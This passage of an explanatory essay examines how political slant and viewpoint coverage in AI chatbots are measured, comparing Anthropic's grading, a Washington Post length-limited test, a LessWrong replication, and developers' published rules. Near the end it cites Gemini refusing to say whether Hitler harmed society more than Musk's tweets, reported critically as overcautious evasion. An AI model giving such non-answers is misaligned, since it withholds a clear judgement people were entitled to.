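When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Claude also graded Gemini and Grok slightly above the Claude models, so it didn't obviously favour its own family. But Hall says that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings, so agreement between two models doesn't show that the public would agree with them.

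The results can diverge widely for the same model. Grok scored 96% in Anthropic's test, but when Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, Americans rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. These results needn't conflict, because a model may argue either side equally well on request and still favour the left when someone asks what the government should do. Anthropic's pairs mostly don't test what happens when someone asks a chatbot a contested question once, without requesting a particular side.

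### How the length limit changes the result

The Washington Post ran a simple coverage test on the Model Slant questions in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It asked models to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%, even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, where presenting both looks a lot like false balance.

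A thirty-word answer has little room for a second view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication that removed the restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
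| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This sensibly excludes questions such as the one about conquest, although a different cut-off would give different figures.

On the questions that remained, GPT-5.5 included both sides in 81.1% of its answers, but LLM judges found at least some preference for the left in 72.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 included both sides every time, and the judges found such a preference in 29.5% of its answers. Many individual answers therefore covered both sides and also favored one, which is better evidence that slant and coverage are separate than the correlation across seven models.

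The replication also raises a doubt about the political scores on OvertonBench. The Post took its system prompt from Model Slant and changed only the length, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Model Slant's answers. That prompt specifies ninth-grade language and calls the answer an "essay", which may encourage a model to argue for one side. If the prompt affected the older models as it did GPT-5.5, the eight models might cover more political views in ordinary use than their scores suggest, but nobody seems to have checked this.

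### What the developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI summarised its rule for contested topics as objectivity by default, with the user in control. Objectivity rules out favouritism but doesn't determine how many positions an answer should include. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency.

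Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic says that in this document it asks Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, which is a demand for symmetry. Its 2025 account of ideal behaviour comes closer to a demand for coverage, because in it Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be able to describe each side in terms that side would accept.

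One character trait Anthropic has used in training is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, a standard that a bland centrist answer would fully meet.

### Whether neutrality is possible, and whether it is enough

Fisher and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, cited by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, that true political neutrality in AI is impossible and not always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. One reason to think it impossible is that a middle position is still a position. Schaul notes that middle positions tend to benefit the stronger side, and Harrison notes that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. For example, where assisted death is illegal, an answer that only recommends caution favours leaving the law as it is. Developers also have to decide which questions are contested and which words are neutral, and people with different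 politics will disagree about both.

Presenting every reasonable view avoids endorsing the middle position, but somebody still has to choose the views. Approximation seems the right standard for both coverage and neutrality. A developer can reduce a slant that readers of all parties notice without proving that the result is perfectly neutral.

There is a decent case for putting neutrality first. Developers can test symmetry by comparing two responses, without a complete list of reasonable views. A slight lean also matters more in a product that millions of people consult than in a single newspaper column. And readers seem to want neutrality. In the 2025 survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted much higher in quality than slanted ones, including those that favoured their own party.

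This last point is weaker than it looks, because people may have liked the unslanted answers for covering a range of arguments. Hall told the Post that people really like it when a model makes the effort to describe all the different arguments. His survey didn't distinguish those answers from bland ones.

Hall supports neutrality only where the evidence is mixed or values compete. As an example of its misuse, he cites Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 gave no verdict on whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets. Where values do compete, he wants models to set out the major perspectives and the trade-offs between them, which is much closer to coverage than to declining to answer. That seems right, particularly for personal moral advice. Someone deciding whether to help a dying parent end their life gains little from an answer that offends nobody but leaves out the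 arguments they need to consider.
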